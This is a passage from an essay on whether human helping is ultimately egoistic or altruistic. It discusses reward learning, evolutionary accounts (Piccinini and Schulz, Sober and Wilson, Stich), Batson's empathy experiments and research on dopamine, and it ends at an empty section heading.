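It is also hard to know how long to wait. The figures above assume a learning rate of 0.2. If it were 0.02, her value would still be 0.55 after ten unrewarded visits and would take about 110 visits to fall to 0.07. At three visits a week, that would take more than eight months, and anyone who stopped watching after a few months might well conclude that her concern was autonomous.

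Some motives last because the person avoids the experiences that would weaken them. Allport points out that one accident can leave somebody with a lifelong fear, even if it never happens again, and he counts this as a motive that doesn't need reinforcement. But a man who nearly drowned and never goes near water again has no safe swims to learn from. His fear might fade quickly if he started swimming again, which suggests that it isn't autonomous in the sense that would trouble Slote.

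Given these difficulties, it isn't surprising that egoists have little evidence for premise 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, last revised in 2023, says that evidence for this kind of dependence "has not been forthcoming". But Allport's examples aren't enough to establish the opposite.

### Maslow on hunger and love

A desire can also depend on a person's general circumstances without depending on the results of acting on it. In *A Theory of Human Motivation*, Maslow (1943) argued that people's needs form a rough order. Food and other bodily needs come first, then safety, love, esteem, and finally self-actualization, his term for doing what one is fitted to do. The later needs appear gradually as people satisfy the earlier ones. A starving man thinks and dreams only of food. Once he has enough to eat and feels safe, he longs for friends or a wife, and may forget that he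 "sneered at love" when he was hungry.

Suppose Ana loses her job and goes hungry for a month. If Maslow is right, she may hardly think about her neighbour, although visiting him would be as rewarding as ever. Her concern comes back when she has enough to eat again. Her concern depended on her being fed, but nobody would conclude that she wanted him to recover in order to get food.

Maslow also imagines a man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect. After nearly starving for six months, he may be willing to take the job back even if it means losing his self-respect. This wouldn't show that he never cared about it. Maslow similarly criticizes psychologists for judging what people want by how they behave in extreme hunger or thirst. He thinks this gives a lopsided picture of human nature, and he blames it partly on how much of the research used rats.

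Maslow thinks the most important exceptions to his order of needs may be people who give up everything for an ideal. He thinks they can do this because people who had plenty of love and security early in life can bear to go without them later. If he is right, some motives depend on satisfactions that a person had as a child and no longer needs, which is closer to Allport's view than to Slote's.

Maslow admits that sound data were scarce, and he drew mainly on his experience with patients. The need for love he describes is also largely a need for a place among other people, and it involves receiving love as well as giving it. So his theory doesn't show that people have unselfish desires, but it does give a clear case of a desire that depends on something without being a desire for that thing.

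### Rachlin on acts and patterns

The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested in 2002 that researchers should explain a single kind act by the pattern of acts it belongs to, rather than look for a reward for that act. His example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. She gets no reward and may die. Rachlin thinks she does it because it is part of a pattern that, as a whole, is worth more to her than her safety.

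He compares this to self-control, and uses a simple game to show how a pattern of choices can earn more overall even though each choice in it earns less at the time. A player repeatedly chooses between X and Y. Each Y earns N points and each X earns N + 3, where N is the number of Ys among the player's last ten choices. X always earns more at that moment, but someone who always chooses X eventually earns 3 points per choice, while someone who always chooses Y eventually earns 10. Similarly, an alcoholic would enjoy each drink more than refusing it, but would still be better off sober.

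The comparison is limited because the patient player eventually gets more points. Rachlin himself says a bank isn't altruistic when it lends money, since it expects repayment. So he has to say that the altruistic pattern is valuable *in itself*, as a symphony is to a listener who would feel cheated if the last three minutes were missing. Praise at home or school may help build the pattern, but he thinks praise can't be what sustains it in a fire. Several commentators complained that he hadn't explained why the whole pattern should be rewarding when its parts aren't.

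If he is right, the calculation about Ana may have followed the wrong value. Suppose she finds a life of looking after people rewarding. Ten thankless visits to one irritable man might then make little difference to her, and her concern could be much more reliable than the table suggests.

But she would also desire something different. Suppose a firefighter is standing next to her outside the burning building and is more likely than she is to get the child out alive. If she wants the child to live, she should let him go in. If she insists on going in herself because standing back would break her pattern, her aim is to keep the pattern, and the child may be worse off.

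## Whose benefit a learned desire to help serves

The critic can accept that Ana wants her neighbour to recover for his own sake, and that her concern for him is reliable. But people probably have the ability to learn from reward because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so the critic can still argue that Ana's desire might be about her neighbour's good but exist for the sake of her own good. Piccinini and Schulz defend a careful version of this idea in *The Ways of Altruism* (2018).

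### Biological and psychological altruism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* (2003) explains that biologists call an organism altruistic when its behaviour increases the expected number of offspring of others and reduces its own. This definition has nothing to do with motives.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, notes that neither biological nor psychological altruism implies the other. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, could be a biological altruist without having a mind. A mother who ultimately wants her child to be well is a psychological altruist, but looking after the child is usually not biologically altruistic, because it helps to spread her genes. Stich measures this by inclusive fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of an organism's genes in later generations. An organism can raise its inclusive fitness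 by having offspring or by helping close relatives, who share many of its genes, to have them.

Suppose Ana is past the age of having children and has no living relatives. Her visits take up a lot of afternoons but don't reduce the number of descendants she will have, so they aren't biologically altruistic, however unselfish her motives are. If she were thirty and the visits kept her from starting a family, they might be biologically altruistic even if she made them only because they felt good.

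### Classical and nonclassical altruism

Piccinini and Schulz start from what they call the helper's decision problem, which is how an organism determines when to help another. The problem is hard because whether helping leads to more offspring for the helper depends on how closely the two are related, whether the other will return the favour, whether the group punishes those who don't help, and other factors. No animal works all this out, so animals need evolved shortcuts that are good enough most of the time.

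Some of these shortcuts are reflexes. A cow gives milk by reflex, for example, and Piccinini and Schulz count this as neither altruistic nor egoistic. Other shortcuts work through desires, which they define as any motivating state that represents a goal, including a sudden urge to help someone.

They then classify desires by their source as well as their content. The source is the mechanism that produces the desire, such as an inborn disposition or a way of learning. A source is egoistic if natural selection favoured it only because it increased the reproductive success of the animals that had it. A source is altruistic if natural selection favoured it at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others. Anything else is neutral, such as a desire that arises as a by-product of some other mechanism. This gives four kinds of motive for helping:

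| Motive | What the helper ultimately wants | Source of the desire | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical altruism | Another's good | Altruistic or neutral | A father who wants his crying baby to be comfortable |
| Nonclassical altruism | Another's good | Egoistic | A soldier whose training has led him to care about his comrades |
| Egoism | The helper's own good | Any | A trader who does a favour to get one back |
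| Impersonal agency | Neither | Any | A volunteer who defends her town because she wants adventure |

Learning from reward is their main example of an egoistic source because even the sea slug can do it, and the ability can hardly have evolved to benefit companions in an animal that lives alone.

### What "for the sake of" means

In their companion paper, *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018), Piccinini and Schulz say that nonclassical altruism generates ultimate desires to help others "for the sake of the organism providing the help". This sounds contradictory, because an ultimate desire to help someone is normally a desire to help them for their own sake.

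The contradiction disappears once we separate the two senses of "sake". In ordinary speech, Ana visits her neighbour for her own sake if her aim is to get something for herself. In Piccinini and Schulz's sense, she wants his recovery for her own sake if the mechanism that produced this desire evolved only because it gave its owners more offspring. That is a claim about her ancestors, and it implies nothing about her aim or even whether the desire does her any good. If she spent all her savings on his treatment and had no children, she would still want his recovery for her own sake in this sense.

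Ana isn't clearly a nonclassical altruist, though. Piccinini and Schulz think reward can only make a desire recur, so something else has to produce it the first time. They doubt that egoism can usually do this, because people seldom know enough to work out that they will benefit from caring about someone. They think the original desire usually comes from classical altruism. If Ana felt some inborn sympathy when she first saw how ill her neighbour looked, and reward then strengthened the desire that came from it, her desire has both classical and nonclassical sources. Piccinini and Schulz allow for such mixed cases.

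The original desire could also have come from something other than inborn sympathy. Leo, for example, adopted the goal of making customers happy because he misread his aunt. But the general point fits the earlier problem about timing, since reward can't strengthen a thought that nobody has had.

Calling reward learning an egoistic source raises a bigger difficulty. The sea slug may show why this kind of learning first evolved, but natural selection may have preserved it in social animals for other reasons too, such as helping human ancestors look after their relatives. It would then be an altruistic source by Piccinini and Schulz's definition, since an egoistic source must have evolved *only* for its owner's benefit. The soldier and Ana would both count as classical altruists, although nothing about either of them had changed.

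### When each kind would evolve

Piccinini and Schulz's main thesis is about when each kind of altruism is adaptive, meaning that it increases inclusive fitness. Classical altruism is adaptive when the desire to help is useful generation after generation, so that nobody needs to learn it. Human babies need care in every society, and if parents had to learn this by trial and error, some babies would die. A reflex wouldn't be enough, because a baby may need food, warmth or a doctor. An inborn desire to help suits needs like this, which are easy to recognise but can be met in many ways. Piccinini and Schulz suggest that the same may be true of a sick partner or an injured member of one's group.

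Nonclassical altruism is adaptive when the value of helping varies between generations but stays fairly constant within a lifetime. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats depend on their companions for food and protection, but some companions take without giving, and animals can join or leave the group. An inborn desire to help every companion would leave an animal open to exploitation, and working out each time whether a companion will return a favour would be too difficult. An animal does better if it learns which companions to help and then simply wants to help them.

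They think this happens to soldiers. Training and combat reward soldiers for looking after one another and punish them for letting one another down, and many come to care about their comrades much as they care about their families.

This is a reasonable account of why both kinds of altruism could have evolved, but it is mostly an argument about what would have been useful. Piccinini and Schulz say it isn't conclusive, and that existing research can't distinguish the two kinds. They predict that strengthening bonds between unrelated people, for example by giving them the hormone oxytocin, and rewarding their desire to help will make them more helpful for a long time, even after the encouragement stops. But the simple learning rule implies that a learned value fades without reward, so if the helpfulness lasted, researchers would still have to find out what was sustaining it.

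### Function and content

Biologists often identify a trait's function as the effect that explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive. So the function of a heart is to pump blood, and the noise is a side effect.

The same reasoning underlies the view, for which Garson cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that if Ana's desire persists because it leads to pleasure, its function is to give her pleasure. On Piccinini and Schulz's account, the mechanism that strengthened the desire also has a function, to increase the number of offspring its owner has. The content of Ana's desire is that her neighbour get well, which is different from both functions.

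So a desire can perform its function without being fulfilled. This would happen if the neighbour's sister phoned with false news that he was better and Ana was pleased.

A critic could accept all this and still call a desire selfish if its function is to benefit the person who has it, whatever the desire is about. But suppose a father gets up at night because his daughter is crying. If his wish to comfort her is inborn, he probably has it because ancestors who felt this way left more descendants, yet hardly anyone would call him selfish for that. If the girl is adopted, the same inborn disposition may get him out of bed even though she carries none of his genes.

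Piccinini and Schulz don't call the father selfish either. They class his desire as classical altruism because they think this disposition evolved partly for the benefit of the child. So on their account, benefit to the helper counts against a desire only if it is the whole evolutionary explanation. This is more defensible than the critic's view. But it means the father and Ana may want the same kind of thing, feel the same way and make the same sacrifices, and differ only in how their ancestors came to have certain mechanisms.

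The evolutionary function of reward learning may still help predict how lasting a learned desire to help will be. If reward learning evolved to adjust helping to social conditions, a desire it produces may weaken where helping stops benefiting the helper. But Ana's neighbour can learn more about her desire by watching how she behaves when he is ungrateful than by studying reward learning in sea slugs.

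Piccinini and Schulz draw a stronger conclusion. They think the gap between altruism and egoism is much narrower than people suppose, and probably less important ethically, though they say the ethical claim needs more argument. The case of Ana and Marta suggests that it does need more. Even if the same kind of learning shaped both women's desires, Marta would take the pill that would make her falsely believe her neighbour had recovered, since all she wants is to feel cheerful, while Ana would keep visiting him. This difference matters a great deal to the neighbour. Piccinini and Schulz themselves insist on the same difference when they discuss empathy, saying that when empathy leads to an ultimate desire to help, any improvement in the helper's mood is only a by-product.

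### Would evolution prefer altruistic parents?

So far, evolution has come in as a possible reason for suspecting unselfish desires. Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that it is instead a reason to believe in them. They considered parental care because children need so much of it, and natural selection must somehow have made parents want to provide it. There are two simple ways it could have done this. An altruistic parent would have an ultimate desire for the child's welfare:

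Desire for the child's welfare → belief that food will help → feeding the child

A hedonistic parent would ultimately want only pleasure and relief from pain, but would feel good when the child did well and bad when the child did badly:

Desire to feel good → belief that neglecting the child will feel bad → desire for the child's welfare → belief that food will help → feeding the child

A parent could also have both motives, which would still make psychological altruism true. Sober and Wilson compared the two designs in three respects:

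- **Availability.** Natural selection can only favour a trait that some ancestors already had. Both designs use beliefs and desires, so they think altruism was as likely to be available as hedonism.
- **Energetic cost.** The designs differ in what the parent wants, and representing "she eats" shouldn't take more calories than representing "I eat".
- **Reliability.** Hedonistic care depends on how the parent feels, or expects to feel, so it can fail in ways that altruistic care can't.

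Altruism therefore does at least as well in every respect and better in one, so they conclude that it is more likely to have evolved.

### Stich on reliability

Stich finds four arguments for the claim about reliability and thinks three of them are weak. One of these is that a parent's pain won't always match what the parent believes about the child. Stich replies that natural selection has often used feelings in this way. For example, fear makes people run from danger, although an ultimate desire to protect oneself could in principle have had the same effect without the feeling.

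The feelings would also have to be the right strength. For instance, seeing one's child thrive would have to bring more pleasure than eating chocolate ice cream. Sober and Wilson say this might take "some tricky engineering". But fear needs similar engineering, because the sight of a tiger has to frighten people more than the risk of stubbing a toe as they run away. The philosopher Edouard Machery added that altruistic parents have the same problem, since their desire to help the child has to outweigh their other ultimate desires.

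Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are more reliable than one. If altruism and hedonism each made a parent help on 90% of the occasions when a child needed it, and worked independently, both would fail on only 1% of occasions. Stich agrees that backups improve reliability, but they also have drawbacks, and people have no backup heart or liver.

The argument he takes seriously is about evidence. A hedonistic parent looks after the child because they believe doing so will feel better than not doing so, and evidence can change that belief. After months of broken sleep, such a mother might reasonably conclude that looking after her baby isn't making her feel better, and her desire to do it, being instrumental, should then weaken. An altruistic mother could conclude the same and still want her baby to be well.

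Stich replies that the hedonistic parent's belief might be a *sub-doxastic state*, his term for a belief-like state that influences reasoning but hardly responds to evidence. The rules of grammar that people use without being able to state them are an example, at least according to Noam Chomsky. A speaker can have completely mistaken beliefs about these rules and go on speaking just as before. If the link between neglecting one's child and feeling bad were stored in this way, no number of sleepless nights would remove it. The parent would still be a hedonist, because the desire for the child's welfare would still derive from a desire to feel good, but the child would get equally reliable care.

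Stich doesn't claim that parents are like this. His conclusion is only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled it out.

### Garson's answer

Garson grants that such a state would make hedonistic parents more reliable, but thinks they would still be less reliable than altruistic ones because their design has more parts that can fail. A mutation might, for example, stop the sub-doxastic state from developing. Very small differences in fitness can have large effects over enough generations, so he still regards the argument as strong evidence for altruism, though not decisive. He also accepts Stich's point that natural selection doesn't always produce the better design.

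This answer is weaker than it looks. Altruistic parents presumably also want pleasure and relief from pain, since they have to eat and avoid injuries like everyone else. Natural selection would therefore have to add one thing to those desires to produce parental care, either a desire for the child's welfare in altruists or a sub-doxastic state in hedonists. A mutation could remove either. Garson is right that the hedonist's reasoning has an extra step, but it isn't clear that this step would fail often enough to matter. In a small population, chance can easily outweigh a very small difference in fitness.

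Sober and Wilson's argument makes it hard to treat egoism as the obvious view that everyone else has to disprove, but it helps less with Ana's case. Although Sober and Wilson hoped to extend the argument from children to other members of the group, a desire that evolved because children always need care differs from one that Ana acquired over two months of visits.

### Why the argument doesn't refute reinforcement hedonism

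The same argument might seem to count against Garson's reinforcement hedonism, on which ultimate desires can be about anything but last only while they are associated with pleasure. On this view, a parent can want the child's welfare as an end, so there is no belief for the evidence to undermine. But the desire would eventually fade if neither looking after the child nor imagining the child well was pleasant any longer. A mechanism that sustained the desire without pleasure might seem more reliable.

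Garson answers that the comparison has changed. Sober and Wilson could assume that altruism and ordinary hedonism need about the same energy because the two differ only in what people ultimately want. Reinforcement hedonism and its rivals differ in the mechanism they propose for keeping desires going. One mechanism might need far more energy than another, and only research on the brain could show which. So even if a mechanism that didn't rely on pleasure would make better parents, it might have needed too much energy to evolve.

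This blocks the argument, but it doesn't support reinforcement hedonism, since the alternative might just as easily need fewer resources. Natural selection might also have left a few especially important desires, such as the desire for one's child to live, outside the control of whatever regulates the others.

### Learning whom to help from one's culture

Evolution may also be only part of the explanation of unselfish desires. In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich (2016) assumes for the sake of argument that Batson's experiments show that some people are altruists. He points out that the participants were all American and nearly all college students. People from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies are unusual on many psychological measures. Altruism might therefore be common in some cultures and rare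 in others, like a taste for very spicy food.

Stich explains how this could happen with two examples. Tom runs every day as a teenager because he wants to make the Olympic team. He later realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, and he doesn't think it serves any other purpose. Emma obeys her community's moral rules as a child because she thinks God will punish her otherwise. As an adult she no longer believes this, but she still wants to obey some of the rules. In both cases an instrumental desire has become ultimate because it remained after the person lost the belief behind it. Stich thinks a desire that began as a means can become ultimate because its status depends on whether the person *now* believes that it serves another desire.

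Stich also describes Chandra Sripada's theory that people have evolved a mechanism that picks up their community's rules and gives them ultimate desires to follow those rules. Groups benefit when everyone follows the same rules, even if other rules would have worked equally well. If a community's rules require people to help the sick, its members will come to want to do this for its own sake. Evolution would explain why they learn their community's rules, but we would need local history to explain why helping the sick is one of them. Stich doesn't claim that all altruism arises this way, and allows that a parent's desire for a child's welfare may be inborn.

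Piccinini and Schulz also discuss adopting rules in this way. They count it as another egoistic source because animals that absorb their group's rules save themselves effort and punishment. Emma would then be a nonclassical altruist if she ultimately wants other people's good.

But that may not be what she wants. Stich describes her as wanting to obey certain rules, and a person can want to obey a rule about helping without caring much about the person it helps. Suppose everyone in Ana's town visits the sick on Sundays, but a doctor says her sick neighbour would recover faster if people left him alone. Ana will be reluctant to stay at home if she ultimately wants to do what her town expects, but she will probably be glad of the doctor's advice if she ultimately wants her neighbour to recover. Stich says researchers need to learn more about other cultures' rules about helping, and to see how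 people there behave in suitable versions of Batson's experiments.

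## Evidence from human and animal experiments

Thought experiments can show what Ana would do if she had a certain motive, but not which motives people actually have. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to find out by putting people in situations where a selfish motive and an unselfish one would lead to different choices. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) explains the method with a story about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually nice one morning to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Because she ignored Frank once she could get to the concert without him, he can tell that she had been nice to him in order to go.

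Batson's experiments on helping let people get some selfish benefit without helping, then count how many help anyway. The results are evidence about what people desire, but they provide little evidence about what caused those desires, because someone who learned to care about others through her mother's praise could behave just like someone who was born caring.

Batson hypothesizes that empathy gives people an ultimate desire for another person's welfare. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. He distinguishes it from personal distress, which is feeling anxious or upset oneself. Many studies have found that people who feel more empathy help more, so the dispute is mainly about why they do.

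### Elaine and the electric shocks

In the best-known of these experiments, from 1981, women students watched a recording of a woman called Elaine, who appeared to receive electric shocks at random intervals while doing a task. The students believed they were watching another student live, but Elaine was working for the researchers. She seemed to find the shocks hard to bear. After the second trial she said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them, and an assistant in the recording suggested that the observer might be willing to take her place. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would.

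As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the researchers varied two things:

- **Empathy.** Each student read a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. For half the students, Elaine's answers were much like their own, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. For the other half, her answers were very different, down to her favourite magazine and whether she would rather live in the town or the country.
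- **Escape.** Half the students could leave if they refused to take Elaine's place. The others would have to watch her go through eight more trials.

These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Batson designed the experiment to rule out the explanation that people help to stop their own distress at seeing someone suffer. If that were their aim, they would help less when they could leave. Students with low empathy did help less in that case, but those with high empathy helped whether or not they could leave, as we would expect if they wanted Elaine to stop suffering.

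Each group had only eleven women, so the difference between 82% and 91% is one person and isn't meaningful. The difference between 18% and 91% is much harder to explain by chance. Batson's group also found the same pattern in further experiments that used a different person in need and other ways of making escape easy.

But when they told people the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", even those with high empathy helped less if they could leave. This fits Kavka's predominant egoism, on which people are unselfish mostly when it requires little sacrifice. It doesn't show that the participants' concern was selfish, because someone can have an unselfish ultimate desire but act on a stronger one.

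An egoist can object that leaving the room isn't much of an escape. If Ana left her neighbour in pain, she would probably think about him all evening, and people with high empathy for Elaine might have expected to keep thinking about her. In 2009, Stocks and colleagues tested this by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the person in need. People who felt more empathy were still more likely to help, even when they expected to stop fairly easily. Leaving would then have given them peace of mind without helping, like the pill that would make Ana believe her neighbour had recovered.

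### Blame and excuses

People might also help because they fear what others will think if they don't. In a 1986 study, Fultz and colleagues had students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who was hoping to find a friend. Some students tried to imagine how Janet felt, while others concentrated on how she got her message across. Each then had a chance to spend time with her. For some of them, nobody, including Janet, would know if they refused. Even in private, the students who had imagined her feelings offered her more time than the others.

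Letting people escape their own consciences is harder, but one experiment in a 1988 study by Batson and colleagues came close by giving them an excuse. Participants could volunteer to take another student's remaining shocks, but would have to pass a test first. Some heard that most students passed it, and others that most failed. Batson and Shaw write that people who only wanted to avoid feeling guilty "should take a dive" on the hard test. They could volunteer, make little effort, and blame their failure on the test.

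People with low empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard, while people with high empathy did better. This result is among the more convincing because the test measured effort, and a person who tries harder when she has a good excuse for failing is probably not just looking for one.

### The pleasure of knowing that help worked

Ana's case raises a different suspicion, that people help for the good feeling they get afterwards, perhaps pride in having helped. To test this, Batson's group told people that they would be able to save another student from electric shocks without giving anything up. Some then learned that they wouldn't get the chance, and some learned that the other student would no longer receive any shocks.

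The mood of people with high empathy improved more whenever the other student escaped the shocks, no matter who or what was responsible. If they had wanted to feel proud of themselves, losing the chance to help should have disappointed them even if the student was safe. In another experiment, people named the colours of printed words while deciding whether to help a young woman who had lost her parents. People name colours more slowly when a word relates to something on their minds. Among those with high empathy, the ones who helped tended to be slower on words about her situation, such as "loss" and "adopt", but not on words like "proud" and "praise".

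These results don't rule out that people help for the pleasure of seeing the other person do well. Ana would get this pleasure even if a doctor had cured her neighbour, because it doesn't depend on who helps. In 1989 the psychologists Smith, Keating and Stotland suggested that people who feel empathy help in order to share in the other person's joy. They argued that empathy should therefore make people help more only when they expect to find out how things went.

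*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on whether people help others in order to share their joy when things improve. In the first, people had a chance to help a young woman, and only some of them expected to hear whether she had improved. In the other two, people learned that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, then chose whether to hear an update. Someone who wants to share in the joy should be keener on an update when good news is likely, while someone who cares about the person may want to know either way. None of the experiments produced the pattern that the joy explanation predicts.

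This makes it less likely that people with high empathy help only to enjoy the outcome. But a person who expects no news can still enjoy imagining that she has made a difference, and Sober and Wilson don't think the experiments rule out the joy explanation.

### Why internal rewards are hard to exclude

Researchers can easily withhold an external reward such as money. An internal reward, such as a clear conscience or a warm feeling, is harder to withhold because people give it to themselves. A defender of egoism can also keep defining the reward more specifically until only helping would bring it.

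Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that people then help in order to cheer themselves up. If so, people should help less when they expect something else to improve their mood. In the experiments that May reviews, they helped just as often. Sober and Wilson replied that sadness is usually about something in particular, so people who are sad about someone in need may believe that no other pleasant experience will cure it. This version of egoism makes the same prediction as altruism, so the experiments aren't evidence for one over the other.

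May argues that this version fails once one spells out what such people want. Suppose Ana ultimately wants to feel normal again and thinks that only her neighbour's recovery will do it. That desire would be egoistic, but it isn't clear why she would think nothing else could help, since other things have presumably cheered her up before. Or suppose she ultimately wants relief *through his getting better*. Then her desire is satisfied only if he benefits, so by May's test it isn't egoistic. The egoist may insist that the neighbour's recovery is only a route to relief, but then it is again unclear why she wouldn't accept a different route.

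Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, questions whether internal rewards are a problem for altruism. Sober and Wilson had compared someone who helps for a warm feeling to a heroin addict who can get heroin only by helping people. Nobody would call the addict an altruist, and they saw no relevant difference between the two. Brunero thinks there usually is a difference, and illustrates it with the example of two people who both want their fathers to be healthy.

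Alice wants her father to be healthy because she believes this will make her mother happy, so she treats his health as a means to her mother's happiness. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and *wanting* this gives him a warm feeling. He may have no belief about what causes the feeling, in which case he isn't using his father's health, or his own desire, as a means to anything. The addict is like Alice because he helps people in the belief that this will get him heroin.

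Brunero's distinction is close to the difference between Ana and Marta, who visits the sick man to feel cheerful. A reward like Barry's helps cause or sustain a desire, which leaves open what the desire is for. Experiments therefore need to exclude only the rewards that people help *in order to* get, not every internal reward they get from helping. That is still difficult, because people may have such an aim without knowing it, but it is much more reasonable than having to find someone who gets no satisfaction from doing good.

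Brunero also points out that internal rewards are just as much of a problem for Sober and Wilson's own argument from evolution. If a parent with a hidden selfish motive would care for a child exactly as an altruistic parent would, natural selection can't favour one over the other.

### Merging, God and other remaining objections

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that experiments had repeatedly confirmed Batson's hypothesis against egoistic alternatives. But they argued that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the other person, not because they feel empathy. If Ana no longer distinguished her neighbour from herself, helping him would just be a way of helping herself.

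The researchers measured oneness in two ways. People chose from seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to show how close they were to the other person. They also rated how much they would use the word "we" to describe the two of them. Neither measure seems able to show that someone no longer distinguishes themselves from the other person, since a couple who choose the most overlapping circles would still know which of them was in pain.

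The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point by distinguishing being similar to someone from being the same person. If Sophia, at 30, saves money for herself at 70, she is looking after her own interests, even if she will be very different by then. She would not be doing so if she gave the money to a stranger who resembled her in every way. For helping to be egoistic in this sense, the helper must believe that she and the other person are the same person, and May thinks that anyone who believed this about two separate bodies would be delusional. The finding about oneness could still have shown that empathy doesn't cause the helping, but Batson and colleagues ran two more experiments that avoided what they saw as flaws in the original method, and found that empathy did make a difference to helping.

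Small samples are also a reasonable worry, because many well-known psychology findings have failed when repeated. McAuliffe and colleagues therefore ran a much larger online study in 2018, with 680 people and a plan registered in advance. Their results clearly supported the link between empathy and helping. But egoists accept that link too, so the results don't show whether empathy produces an ultimate desire for the other person's welfare.

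Some egoistic explanations remain almost untested. A student who refused to befriend Janet in private might still have believed that God was watching and would punish her, and a sealed envelope could not remove that motive. Cialdini has also complained that Batson tries to rule out egoistic motives one at a time. One selfish motive might explain what people did for Elaine and another what they did for Janet. Batson replies that no combination of the known egoistic explanations fits all the results. He may be right, but egoism is very hard to refute if its defenders can propose a different motive for each experiment.

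The experiments also leave open the possibility that people took Elaine's place because they ultimately wanted to do the right thing or to follow a rule about helping. Egoism would then be false, but altruism might be false too. Batson himself says that there is no clear evidence on whether people ever have a moral principle as an ultimate goal. So the experiments give fairly good evidence against several popular forms of egoism, and somewhat weaker evidence that people ultimately want others to be well.

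### Wanting without liking

Batson's experiments test particular selfish aims. Research on the brain addresses the more general question of whether pleasure plays the part in motivation that hedonists think it does. Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an animal gets from something, from "wanting", the pull that makes the animal go after it. Rats can't report pleasure, but they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face.

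Berridge and others have found that wanting and liking can come apart:

- When he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in certain parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved next to their food. But when the researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as before.
- Mice with a mutation that raised their dopamine levels went after a sweet reward more eagerly than other mice, but showed no more signs of enjoying it.
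- Electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made some rats eat a great deal. Their faces showed no more pleasure in the taste during the stimulation, and if anything more disgust.

Studies of people have similar findings. Some patients with Parkinson's disease start to take their dopamine medication compulsively. In 2006, Andrew Evans and colleagues found that the medication released more dopamine in these patients than in other patients, and that the amount released correlated with how much they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it. In a small preliminary study, Marco Leyton and colleagues temporarily lowered dopamine in people who used cocaine. The participants craved the drug less but felt as much euphoria from it.

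These findings are about what causes and sustains motivation, and they bear on Garson's two kinds of hedonism differently. Inferential hedonism is about the content of desires, since it says that people ultimately want only pleasure and relief from pain. A man who craves a drug while knowing that he will hardly enjoy it is not a clear counterexample, because he may want relief from the unpleasant craving, which would be a hedonistic motive. The mouse findings are not much help in testing the claim either, because nobody knows what the mice expected.

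Berridge's "wanting" also may not be a desire in the philosophers' sense. He puts the word in quotation marks because he means an urge that cues can trigger and that may go against what a person wants on reflection. An urge to reach for a cigarette needn't involve any thought about what would be good for anyone. Finding that dopamine drives such urges doesn't show that it also drives Ana's plans for her neighbour.

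The findings are harder to reconcile with reinforcement hedonism, which says that ultimate desires last only because of their association with the agent's pleasure. If wanting can grow without any increase in pleasure, something other than pleasure can strengthen motives. But the mice still liked the sweet reward, so that pleasure could have sustained their wanting. A better test would be a desire that lasted for years even though neither fulfilling it nor imagining it fulfilled brought any pleasure. Addiction may come close, but many addicts probably still enjoy the thought of the drug.

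Garson says his view would be in trouble if a single cause produced pleasure and reinforcement as separate effects. Suppose Ana sees her neighbour eat his soup, and this triggers a dopamine signal that both makes her feel good and strengthens her desire for his recovery. If a drug blocked the good feeling but not the strengthening, she would still want him to be well. Her pleasure would then be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

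In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues provided some evidence about the strengthening. They gave rats a new cue alongside one that already predicted the reward, which normally prevents rats from learning about the new cue. But the rats did learn about it when the researchers used light to activate dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived. So the dopamine signal itself seems able to cause learning. However, rats will also work to get this kind of stimulation, and it may feel pleasant to them. To meet Garson's condition fully, researchers would have to block the pleasure and show that the desire still grew stronger.

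Even if they managed this, they would refute only hedonism. They wouldn't show that anyone is altruistic, because a dopamine signal can strengthen the desire for fame or revenge as easily as the desire for a neighbour's recovery.

### Sripada's two systems

Chandra Sripada thinks neuroscience counts against egoism as well as hedonism. *Psychological Altruism from a Biological Point of View* (Sripada 2013) relies on a model in which two systems govern human motivation. The reward system learns which situations lead to rewarding outcomes if the person acts in a certain way. The hedonic system produces pleasure, which signals that a rewarding outcome is actually coming about.

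In Ana's case, the reward system would learn that company and decent meals lead to her neighbour's recovery. Her pleasure at finding him up and dressed would then signal that he is recovering. Sripada argues that hedonism mistakes pleasure for the reward, when its function is to represent that the reward has arrived. He adds that the evidence doesn't support egoism's predictions about the activity of these two systems.

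The argument about pleasure fits well with Butler's idea that people enjoy getting what they already wanted. But pleasure may have evolved as a signal and still be what Marta wants when she visits the sick, so its function doesn't tell us what people desire. The model explains how Ana *could* want her neighbour's recovery and enjoy it without wanting the enjoyment, but it doesn't show that everybody is like her.

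The argument against egoism has a stronger conclusion and weaker support. A brain scan can show that a region responds when someone helps another person, but the same region might respond whether the helper wanted the other person to be well or wanted to think well of herself. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need to combine scans with choices like those in Batson's experiments.

### Learning for someone else's reward

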